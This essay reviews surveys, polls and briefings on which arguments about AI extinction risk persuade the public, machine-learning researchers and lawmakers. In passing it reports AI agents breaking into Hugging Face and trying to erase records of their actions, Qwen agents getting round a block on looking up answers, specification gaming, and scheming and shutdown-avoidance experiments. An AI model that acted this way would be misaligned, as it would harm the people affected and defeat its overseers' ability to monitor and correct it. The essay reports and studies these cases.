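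Support for regulation followed a different pattern. Johanna asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles raised support compared with the control group. The hopeful article had the highest average, but the differences between the three articles were not statistically significant. The data therefore don't establish the claim, in an automatic summary posted with the results, that hope "creates greater support for AI regulation".

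The fearful article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development. Both the fearful and hopeful articles made people slightly more likely to say they would look for information about the risks or start a conversation about them.

Johanna's explanation is that people support regulation when they are afraid and also believe it would work, and the hopeful article did more to strengthen that belief. This makes sense, since there is little reason to support a rule that won't help. But the experiment randomly assigned articles, not feelings. Someone who already distrusted AI companies might be both more frightened by an article and more in favour of regulation, even if the fear didn't cause the support.

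A commenter also pointed out that the study used only one article for each mood. The hopeful article contained facts about safety work that the fearful one lacked, so those facts may have caused the effect attributed to its tone. Johanna admits to testing too many things without firm hypotheses and asks readers to treat the results with caution. The finding that an article can raise concern at all is more reliable than the finding about which mood raises it most.

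### An evening at Harvard

The largest change in opinion comes from the study with the weakest design. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, now the president of MIRI, gave a public talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him and raised objections for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

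*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience before and after the event. It asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if the companies developing it faced little interference. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both times. The median estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

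That jump overstates how much people's answers changed. People chose from seven ranges, and the medians of 50 and 70 are the midpoints of two neighbouring ones, 40 to 60 and 60 to 80 per cent. The median can rise by 20 points when a few people near the middle move up one range. The mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one.

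Newcomers moved most:

| How much people had heard about the subject | Number | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One more person had heard nothing at all.) The fall among experts comes from just two people, so it may mean nothing. The rest of the pattern is consistent with people responding to the arguments, since those who have read a lot about AI risk have probably heard them already. It is also consistent with people who lack a settled view being easier for any confident speaker to sway. Newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose the most.

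Chance is a poor explanation for the overall rise. Of the 35 people who changed their answers, 29 moved up. Kestin and Soares calculate that this result is 3,734 times as likely if the true share moving up was 29 out of 35 as it is if up and down were equally likely. Other explanations remain possible. No control group heard a different talk, so nobody can separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of answering the same question again right after hearing the speaker's own answer. The survey was anonymous, which reduces social pressure but does not remove it. The speaker was also one of the two people who wrote up the results.

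The audience was also unusual, having given up an evening for a talk with extinction in the title. Before the talk, they put the risk at about even odds, and 93 per cent agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that the risk of extinction should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent in a national poll of voters in 2023 and about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The results show how people can respond when they are willing to listen, but they are little evidence of how people who would never have come would respond.

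### Why the answers differ

| | Who took part | What they received | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 Americans | Short messages, four at a time | Which message people preferred |
| AI Impacts | About 570 Americans | One short argument | Estimated risk, before and after |
| Johanna | 1,200 Americans | One article | Perceived risk and support for policies, against a control group |
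| Kestin and Soares | 89 people at a talk | About an hour of talk and discussion | Estimated risk, before and after |

These results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. The MaxDiff survey compared an extinction message with messages about jobs and children. The other three studies made no such comparison and measured whether people worried more about AI after reading or hearing the extinction message. A warning about extinction can rank below other messages and still make people more worried than no message would.

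The time available also matters. Explaining why a machine might resist being switched off takes several steps, which don't fit in a single sentence, whereas "AI could take your job" needs no explanation. The comparison of short messages therefore favours dangers that people already understand. The harder argument is most likely to persuade people who spend an hour with a speaker. On average, the Harvard event shifted people's views about five times as far as one of AI Impacts' arguments did, but the comparison is loose because the audiences differed.

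Counterarguments seem to have weakened the case for AI risk more in the survey than at Harvard, perhaps because people in the survey read each objection without a reply. At Harvard, Kestin put objections to Soares in person, and Soares could respond. One objection was that language models learn from human writing and so may be better at interpreting human values. A commenter on the survey suggested printing a response after each counterargument to see whether the estimates would recover. The Harvard result is consistent with the idea that replies help, but doesn't test it. Such a test would be useful to anyone writing about AI risk, because an honest account has to include the objections.

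Campaigners may care less about any of these measures than about what people do next. The gap between believing in a danger and making it a priority can be very wide. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, run from 29 May to 3 June 2026, in which 27 per cent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction and did not name AI, which leaves about 2 per cent who did both. So roughly one in 13 of the voters who expected extinction treated AI as a top issue, barely a higher share than among voters in general.

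So raising people's estimates of the risk may do very little by itself. This supports the practical advice in Trippenbach and colleagues' paper better than their own survey does, but it doesn't prove that talking about jobs would be more effective, because people can also worry about AI and jobs without voting on that basis.

### Polls after the summer of 2026

Jain's poll and the MaxDiff survey came before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and before the heads of the leading AI companies called for a slower pace in September. If messages about extinction do badly because extinction seems abstract, these events should have made them more persuasive. Several organisations polled Americans in the weeks that followed.

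Extinction still came last in the poll that most resembles a ranking. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) gives the share of people who see a "high risk" of each of five outcomes:

| Outcome | "High risk" |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| Loss of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
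| More economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

Hacking ranked highest, shortly after the agents had done it. This fits the theory that people respond to concrete cases, but there is no earlier figure from the same question to compare it with. The question was also about how likely each outcome is, and extinction can be the least likely outcome and still deserve the most attention. Even though extinction ranked last, a third of the country saw a high risk of it, which is a remarkably large share.

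Democrats were more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of extinction, by 40 per cent to 24 per cent. The parties were closer together in a mid-September poll for Politico, where the same share on the left and the right thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 17 per cent of the 2,064 adults polled held this view, while 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one.

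How much public concern a poll finds depends partly on the question. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Politico's figure is 63 per cent with people who saw a moderate risk and 37 per cent without them, which is close to ABC's 33 per cent. These polls may well measure similar opinions with different cut-off points, much as AI Impacts got different estimates from buttons and sliders.

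People also worry more about humans misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52 per cent said they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent said they worried more about AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI will act on its own to hurt people, and that even more worry about misuse. This resembles the finding that arguments about human processes did better than the one about a second species. A speaker who starts with the gorilla analogy is therefore starting with the danger that fewer people already worry about.

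Control did much better when the question was about what the government should do. In a late-September poll reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Fewer said so of technological innovation or competition with China. So "keep AI under human control" does about as well as jobs, while "human extinction" does much worse, even though people who warn about extinction are mostly warning about a loss of control. The wording may put people off, or they may want control for ordinary reasons and not connect it with extinction. Respondents in this poll could also rate everything as important, which a MaxDiff survey doesn't allow.

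Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota who spoke to Ortutay and Sanders, shows how one person can have both worries. His main concern was that self-driving trucks would take his job, but he also brought up *The Terminator*, in which robots come back to kill everybody, and said that people relate to it. He said he could do nothing to control how AI turned out.

It is hard to tell how much the summer's events changed public opinion. *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, in The Straits Times, describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 39 per cent said in September that AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 per cent in August. A survey of 1,277 people could easily produce a 3-point difference by chance. Quinnipiac found that 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Neither question was about extinction,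 however, so opinion on that could have changed even if the answers to these questions did not. Repeating the MaxDiff survey with the same 18 messages would show whether extinction has gained on jobs since October 2025.

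## What convinces machine-learning researchers and engineers?

The people polled in summer 2026 mostly know AI as users, whereas machine-learning researchers build it, and many have watched a program exploit a badly chosen score. Common advice is therefore to show researchers real cases of specification gaming and save the gorilla and genie analogies for other audiences. Several surveys are relevant to this advice, but none tests it directly.

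### Is AI a tool or an agent?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10 per cent answered. Two thirds of the participants were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were AI safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship in Cambridge that Field also held.

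Participants said how much they agreed with nine statements. People who thought future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that people could always turn off an AI system that behaved badly. People who expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control tended to think that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. Field calls the first set of views "AI as a controllable tool" and the second "AI as an uncontrollable agent".

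Researchers don't divide neatly into two camps, though. At least 20 per cent must have agreed both that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that such risks are overstated, because 77 per cent agreed with the first statement and 43 per cent with the second. The same correlations would appear if most people were somewhere between the two views.

The clusters suggest why the comparison with apes might fail with this audience. Field says that people who hold the agent view think of future AI as more like a species than a tool, and the gorilla problem starts from that idea. Someone who thinks of AI as software without goals has no reason to start there, and may reply that people have never lost power to software such as a compiler. They may find the boat that circled a lagoon easier to accept, since a tool can malfunction. But this is a guess, because Field didn't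 ask anyone about gorillas or boats.

### Unfamiliar words or unfamiliar ideas?

Field also asked how well participants knew four AI safety terms. One was scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Another was coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's idea that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed.

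| Term | Know it well or fairly well | Know a little | Never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 47% | 20% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 23% | 19% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 21% | 16% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 8% | 15% | 77% |

The "know a little" column is what remains after subtracting the two shares Field published. According to the paper's abstract, only 21 per cent "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well. At least 37 per cent knew a little about it, and others had heard the name.

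Participants who knew these terms were more worried, and Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. But the link is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. The gap was wider on whether people could always turn AI off. Only 15 per cent of those familiar with scalable oversight thought so, compared with 41 per cent of the others, but only about 25 people were familiar with the term. Some of them were presumably safety researchers, who know the term from work they may have chosen because they were already worried.

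People can also know an idea without knowing its name. Of the same participants, 43 per cent had never heard of "empirical risk minimization" or had only heard the term, though it is the textbook name for something most of them do whenever they train a model. And 51 per cent expected advanced AI to develop self-preservation drives, while fewer knew even a little about instrumental convergence.

We learn more by explaining the argument to researchers and seeing whether they accept it. Vael Gates, an AI safety researcher, did this in February and March 2022 in interviews with 97 AI researchers, nearly all chosen from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or another large conference. Gates asked what they thought of the arguments that highly intelligent systems won't optimize exactly what their designers intended and that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. The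 researchers were divided on both. Some of those who disagreed said that testing would reveal the problem before release, or that nobody would give a system an objective that caused it. These are substantive disagreements that learning the vocabulary wouldn't settle.

When Gates contacted the interviewees five or six months later, 51 per cent said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said it had led them to do something new at work. These are self-reports, and Gates had no comparison group, but the result is still more encouraging than any from giving researchers a short text.

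### Four texts and 87 readers

Field took the nine statements from objections in 42 of Gates's interviews, and participants rated them twice, before and after reading a passage. The survey software gave each person one of four passages at random:

- an excerpt from "Of Myths and Moonshine", a 2014 essay by Stuart Russell about alignment
- Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an older warning that is mostly about other technologies
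- a vivid scenario of the near future from Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"
- a *WIRED* article about preventing the misuse of AI, which mentions neither AGI nor existential risk and served as the control.

Participants found Russell's excerpt the most plausible and convincing. Their written complaints were mainly about evidence. One participant called a passage "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Two others objected to predicting the future by extending a trend line, and one of those two said they would be rich from the stock market if this worked.

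None of the passages changed people's beliefs by a statistically significant amount, although beliefs moved slightly towards concern. Field thinks this supports the idea that experts' worldviews are hard to shift. But only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each passage. A difference between the final answers of two groups that small would need to be about 0.85 standard deviations, or a full point on the five-point scale, to have an 80 per cent chance of being detected.

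Asking the same people twice makes the comparison more sensitive. If their first and second answers correlated at 0.8, for example, the survey could reliably detect a difference of about 0.6 points. It would still probably miss the effect of a passage that moved one reader in four by one point. So the result is good evidence that none of the passages converted most of its readers, but it can't show that they had no effect or that they all worked equally well. Another 24 people dropped out before the final part, so the survey missed the reaction of anyone who left because a passage annoyed them.

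### What researchers liked to read in 2022

In an earlier study, Gates and Collin Burns showed introductions to AI safety to 28 researchers picked at random from people with papers at three large machine-learning conferences in 2021. The researchers rated how much they liked each text, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

"More Is Different for AI", a series of posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, came first, followed by a talk by Gates about researchers' opinions and an essay by Sam Bowman addressed to researchers who work on language. Russell's essay came fifth of eight. A text by Ajeya Cotra, who also used the baby chimpanzee analogy, and a talk by Joe Carlsmith took the last two places. In their comments, the researchers often said they disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear, and wanted to hear from AI researchers and see empirical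 evidence. Gates concluded that they preferred technical material by and for machine-learning researchers.

A commenter pointed out that the study measured whether people liked a text, which may differ from whether it convinced them to take the risk seriously. Steinhardt's posts contain little about AI risk, and the commenter thought an article that never mentioned the subject could have won. AI Impacts had the same problem with its decoy argument about music.

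A text's rank also depends on the texts it is compared with. Russell's essay ranked in the middle of Gates's list but came first in Field's survey, where it competed with a magazine article, a dramatic scenario and an essay mostly about other technologies. The texts in Gates's study also differed in author, length, subject and style, so nobody can tell which of these the researchers were responding to.

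### Does specification gaming suit them better?

Limited data supports two parts of the common advice. Researchers in 2022 said they preferred technical writing, and they asked for evidence. Some of Gates's interviewees who didn't want to work on alignment said they would first need to see examples of the problem in current systems.

The rest of the advice is inferred from those stated preferences, and someone who asks for evidence may not change their mind when they get it. Neither Field nor Gates compared a text about specification gaming with an otherwise identical text about gorillas or genies. There is also little sign that such analogies put researchers off. Russell, who often tells the story of King Midas, wrote the passage that Field's participants found most convincing.

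Some cases of specification gaming might reassure an engineer. OpenAI's researchers noticed what the boat was doing, which fits the view that testing catches these problems. A better example for someone with that view would be one where testing or repair failed, such as the Qwen agents that got round their developers' attempt to stop them looking up answers. But nobody has shown that such an example persuades people who hold that view.

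A proper experiment would be hard to run on this audience. At a response rate of 10 per cent, researchers would have to send about 26,000 invitations to fill two groups large enough to detect the average effect of a political metaphor. To detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, they would need about 3,500.

### Has the audience changed?

Gates held those interviews before the release of ChatGPT, so they are best read as a record of what researchers thought at the time. The largest surveys of researchers since then come from AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which had 2,778 participants. On one version of the question, the median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment at 5 per cent.

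AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. It invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses and analysed 1,580 responses. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, the median doubled to 10 per cent. The average rose much less, from 16.2 per cent in 2023 (the figure Kestin and Soares quote) to 18.3 per cent. Many people probably answer in round numbers such as 5 and 10, so the median can jump when a fairly small number change their answers.

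Researchers' views on how fast AI should progress barely changed between 2023 and 2024. The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers* reports that in 2023 about 35 per cent wanted faster progress and about as many wanted slower. In the 2024 round, 34 per cent wanted faster progress and 34 per cent wanted slower, although the share who wanted it to be "much slower" rose from 5 to 9 per cent.

Researchers also worry more about other dangers. In the 2024 round, 83 per cent thought AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46 per cent thought the same of a powerful AI system with badly set goals. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. Like many voters, a researcher can think a catastrophe is fairly likely and still have other priorities.

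The low response rates make all these figures uncertain. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suggested that researchers who aren't concerned about AI risk may never open the survey. Busy people who are very concerned may not answer either, so the direction of the error is unclear.

In October 2026 the news site Cybernews ran a newer but smaller survey, of 103 researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that nearly 40 per cent wanted developers to slow down work on the most advanced AI, and 30 per cent found it very plausible that a self-improving system would be a major risk to humanity within five years. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which apparently describes the same survey, says that more than half favoured slowing or stopping. A sample of this size has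 a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, and AI Impacts asked a different question, so the results do not show that support for slowing down has grown since 2024.

### Researchers inside the AI companies

The AI Impacts surveys probably include too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences the surveys use to find participants. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven from those companies and four who had left them. Twenty of the researchers considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The sample was not representative, because 182 people had received invitations and ten of the participants came through recommendations or professional contacts.

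The interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave. Company researchers took rapid self-improvement more seriously than academics did, and one put this down to "first-person experience of how fast things have gone". This person said people inside the companies remember the arguments sceptics made two and four years ago and have seen them turn out false. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and one said anyone who raised the subject risked looking like a crackpot.

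That experience may have convinced people, but other explanations are possible. Some participants said that believers are more likely to join these companies, and sceptics pointed out that the companies have a financial incentive to exaggerate what their systems can do.

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Shivam explains in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* that the letter asks governments to have a way of slowing AI down in case they need it, and does not call for a pause. According to a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,134 people had signed by the end of that day, 267 of them anonymously.

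A letter like this shows less about what researchers think than a survey would. Nobody knows how many employees saw it and decided not to sign, so the signatures can't be turned into a percentage. They also don't distinguish employees who thought a catastrophe was likely from those who merely wanted governments to be prepared. The pressure on employees is hard to judge too. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, which would have made it easier for their staff to sign and perhaps awkward for some of them to refuse.

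The letter does show that more than a thousand people at these companies, including some of the most senior, backed a statement that AI progress could outpace people's ability to control it. The surveys of conference authors couldn't have shown that.

It says little about what convinced them. Only 70 of the signatories left a public comment, and the ones journalists quoted are mostly about speed and competition. Stephanie Chan of Google wrote that after ten years of working on AI, she is still surprised by how fast it advances. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI, whom ACS quotes in *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data*, listed what AI systems had learned to do in four years. Both comments fit the accounts of first-hand experience in the interviews, but journalists chose which comments to print.

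Most of what technology executives have said is also poor evidence of what persuades them. In September 2026, Sam Altman and Elon Musk both backed Dario Amodei's call to slow down, but their agreement doesn't show which argument persuaded them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called his essay on the subject "An Alien Mind". According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. The essay's title shows that a leading engineer may describe AI as an alien rather than a tool, but not that the image changed his mind or anyone else's.

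Amodei did explain why he changed his position. He said that slowing down made little sense to him in 2023, because AI systems then could not act coherently on their own or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that he now considers the situation "totally different", because current systems provide much more evidence of what they can do and how they fail. This is one executive's account of his own reasons, and his company has a commercial interest in how governments regulate AI. But he helped write the original 2016 report on the boat, so he had known about specification gaming for seven years and still saw little sense in slowing down in 2023.

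## What do lawmakers and security officials respond to?

A bad comparison may waste a researcher's time, but it can lead a lawmaker or judge to put the wrong agency in charge of AI or make the wrong people pay for the harm it does. In *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas reviews how comparisons affect a technology at five stages: what engineers invent, how academics study its effects, which problems governments take up, how officials frame the options, and how legislatures and courts treat the result.

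Several of his examples come from other technologies. Engineers and investors kept believing in electric cars after General Motors cancelled its EV1 model, partly because people had begun to call such cars "computers on wheels". Campaigners strengthened their case against landmines and blinding lasers by emphasizing the injuries these weapons cause, but the same approach worked less well against "killer robots".

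### Different comparisons, different laws

For more than a decade, the US military called the internet and related systems "cyberspace" and treated it as a domain of conflict like land, sea, air and space. According to Maas, this framing expanded the military's role in cybersecurity and supported the creation of US Cyber Command. "Information superhighway", another popular name for the internet, suggests public infrastructure under a civilian regulator. But the word's effect is hard to judge, because the Pentagon had networks to defend and might have set up a cyber command whatever people called the internet.

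Maas also discusses who is liable when a chatbot produces a false or unlawful statement. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for what their users post. A court might give a chatbot's developer some of the same protection if it compared the chatbot to a search engine, but could hold the developer responsible if it regarded the chatbot as an "information content provider", which creates material rather than finding it.

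Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells people that a dentist was convicted of fraud. If a search engine had led them to a web page with that claim, the dentist could sue whoever wrote the page. But if the chatbot made the claim up, there is no other writer to sue. That difference seems more important than the fact that people type questions into both.

Maas sorts his 55 comparisons into five categories: what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, and what side effects it has. The comparisons with apes, genies, nuclear weapons and systems that game their goals fall into four different categories, if one matches each to the nearest entry in *AI is Like…*:

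| Comparison | Category | Nearest entry | What it emphasizes to policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apes | How people relate to AI | Next evolutionary stage or successor | The long course of history, and the ethics of a posthuman future |
| Genie | What AI is | Supernatural entity, such as a demon | A force beyond human understanding or control |
| Nuclear weapons | What people use AI for | Critical strategic asset | Geopolitics, races between states, proliferation |
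| Systems that game their goals | How AI works | Optimization process | Wrong targets, flawed measures, reward hacking |

Governments have departments that deal with geopolitics and proliferation, but none that deals with the possibility of another species or machine succeeding humans. This is a reason to expect officials to find the nuclear comparison easier to use than the ape comparison, but it doesn't show that they find it more convincing.

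### What a campaigner saw in 140 briefings

Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, Leticia García Martínez of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, briefed more than 70 members of the UK Parliament and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she estimates that 80 to 85 per cent were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using a chatbot now and then. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, so offices rarely had anyone who could look into the subject.

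García Martínez found that she had little success when she opened by saying that AI could cause human extinction, because listeners would ask how, and she lacked the standing to be believed. She preferred to hand parliamentarians the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement with its list of signatories. They would read the names and sometimes remark that even Bill Gates had signed. She could then ask what had worried these people and begin to explain. The statement contains no figure for the risk, unlike the appeal to experts that did badly in AI Impacts' survey.

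Some listeners objected that chief executives exaggerate the danger to attract investment. She answered that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak freely and that some employees had been willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to warn the public.

She also compared AI to bridges, medicines and aircraft, which their makers must show are safe before the public uses them. Parliamentarians usually understood this, but the conversation could drift to bridges. Engineers can work out what load a bridge will bear because they know why bridges fall down, but the comparison hides the fact that nobody can do the same for a superintelligence. A rule requiring proof of safety would therefore amount to a ban on superintelligence until somebody could. That would suit ControlAI, but a lawmaker thinking of a bridge inspection might believe they had agreed to something much milder.

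García Martínez explained loss of control with short phrases that a politician could repeat, such as "AI is grown, not built", and with an experiment on scheming by the research group Apollo Research. She often showed people an article about the experiment from *The Times*, whose headline said ChatGPT had tried to stop itself from being shut down. The experiment is part of the research that Summerfield and colleagues criticized. The paper's title claims only that models are capable of scheming, a weaker claim than a busy reader would take from the headline.

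Other objections had little to do with the technical argument. One member of staff said ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones!" A parliamentarian was sure that a company's board would stop any system that posed an unacceptable risk. Others asked how anyone could manage something as powerful as AI when governments couldn't even get videos of suicides off the internet. García Martínez replied that people can't uninvent a technology once it's released, so they should act before then. She didn't mention a genie, but her reply matches the cautious version of the proverb about the bottle, and the objection matches the resigned version.

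The remark about recipes suggests that lawmakers judge AI by the AI they have used. *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that the Senate's own rules limit that experience, allowing offices to use chatbots such as ChatGPT but none of the more advanced tools that the debate over AI safety is about.

### What the signatures show

When ControlAI first showed people its campaign statement, several MPs and staff members told García Martínez that nobody would sign anything with the word "extinction" in it. One in three of the lawmakers she met in that first period agreed to support the statement in public. Her follow-up, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, covers the period to February 2026, by which time more than 100 parliamentarians had signed.

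These insiders were clearly wrong, and much of the advice about what officials will accept comes from people like them. But the signatures don't prove that the warning about extinction persuaded MPs, who could have signed because of any part of the statement. It says that Nobel Prize winners, scientists and chief executives have called the risk of extinction a priority, which an MP can accept as true without agreeing with them. It also praises specialised AI for helping growth and public services, warns that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation.

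Lawmakers also cared who else had signed. García Martínez says that the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to get. Once she had 40 or 50, supporters began to introduce her to colleagues, constituents were writing to their MPs, and MPs found it easier to join people they trusted. She noticed little difference between the parties. Meetings depended more on whether the MP had a background in computer science or an interest in other problems that need countries to cooperate, such as climate change.

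All of this comes from an interested party. She is candid about mistakes, and she counts signatures because, she warns, politicians are too polite to say a meeting was a waste of time. But the people she met had chosen to accept an invitation, and no comparable group heard a different pitch. Two thirds of those she had met by May 2025 did not sign. Peers can also read a more neutral briefing from the House of Lords Library, which says that experts have identified theoretical ways people could lose control of AI, but that it is uncertain how likely this is or how much it would matter.

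One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask "what can I do about it?", and García Martínez now brings up possible next steps earlier. Some members have since taken such steps by calling for a ban on superintelligence in debates and articles. The subject came up in two House of Lords debates in January 2026. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* describes a bill that ControlAI drafted and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced. It is a private member's bill, and these very rarely become law. Eleven MPs from three parties also sponsored an amendment that would recognize superintelligence as a threat to national security, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a forum post. ControlAI can reasonably claim credit for the text of its bill, but it is harder to say how much its briefings contributed to the rest, since García Martínez herself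 mentions deepfakes and the visible pace of AI as other reasons for the growing interest.

### Congress and a "little Chernobyl"

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic after four months and given up his shares, wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Several current employees publicly agreed with him. Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, then called for urgent action.

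They disagreed on what action to take. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar wanted to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Ruben Gallego proposed a special committee. The Republican Nathaniel Moran wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for prudent policymaking. Republican leaders in the House gave no sign that they considered the matter urgent.

One senior Democrat, who spoke anonymously, said Coxon was wrong and that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their credibility. The lawmaker still supported the special committee, because it would save their staff from having to learn about AI. A politician who isn't persuaded by a warning may still vote for what its author wants, so it is risky to treat votes as a measure of belief.

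On 16 September Sanders held a private briefing for senators from both parties. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the planned speakers as Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Hinton told members of Congress that they had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to put safeguards in place, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026), which cites NBC News. He called the attack a "little Chernobyl".

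The Soviet government admitted the Chernobyl accident only after monitors in Sweden had detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires countries to notify each other of such accidents. A lawmaker who thinks of Chernobyl is therefore more likely to ask about reporting and safety rules than about a rival's arsenal. But the attack on Hugging Face, unlike Chernobyl, killed nobody. An AI accident also produces no radiation for a neighbouring country to detect, so a government or company could hide one more easily.

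Mint's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns humans running out of time* reports Representative Ted Lieu's comment that the attack showed how fast some AI risks can go from imagined scenarios to real events. It also describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which Lieu and Moran had proposed to require developers to keep the ability to slow, pause or shut down systems that pose serious risks. Solender had described Lieu as already promoting the bill, and Sanders as preparing his ban, several days before Hinton gave his warning, so the warning did not prompt the bill.

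Hinton's audience may have found the attack more convincing than any analogy, but an incident can also suggest too narrow a remedy, such as a kill switch for AI agents that have run out of control. A kill switch helps only if somebody knows when to use it, which was Norbert Wiener's point about the bottle factory. The agents in this attack tried to erase the records of what they had done, so a law written with it in mind would need to cover monitoring as well as shutdown.

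### Two executives at the Security Council

A week later, on 23 September, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei addressed the United Nations Security Council. Altman said that AI could be like a renaissance or like "a new industrial revolution of upheaval and disarray" (ABC News, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*, 2026). He warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI" (Mint, *AI at UNGA 2026*, 2026), but also cautioned against "doomerism".

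Amodei stayed closer to the Council's usual business. He called the problem the most important issue in global security, and warned of both losing control of AI and terrorists using it to make biological weapons. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), his requests included a ban on using AI to develop such weapons, common standards for testing models, and international reporting of serious incidents.

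The governments' answers were as follows:

- Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies.
- France's foreign minister called for an international framework of rules.
- China's ambassador wanted stronger regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders.
- Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, opposed a global regulator and wanted countries to build their own expertise and share good practice.

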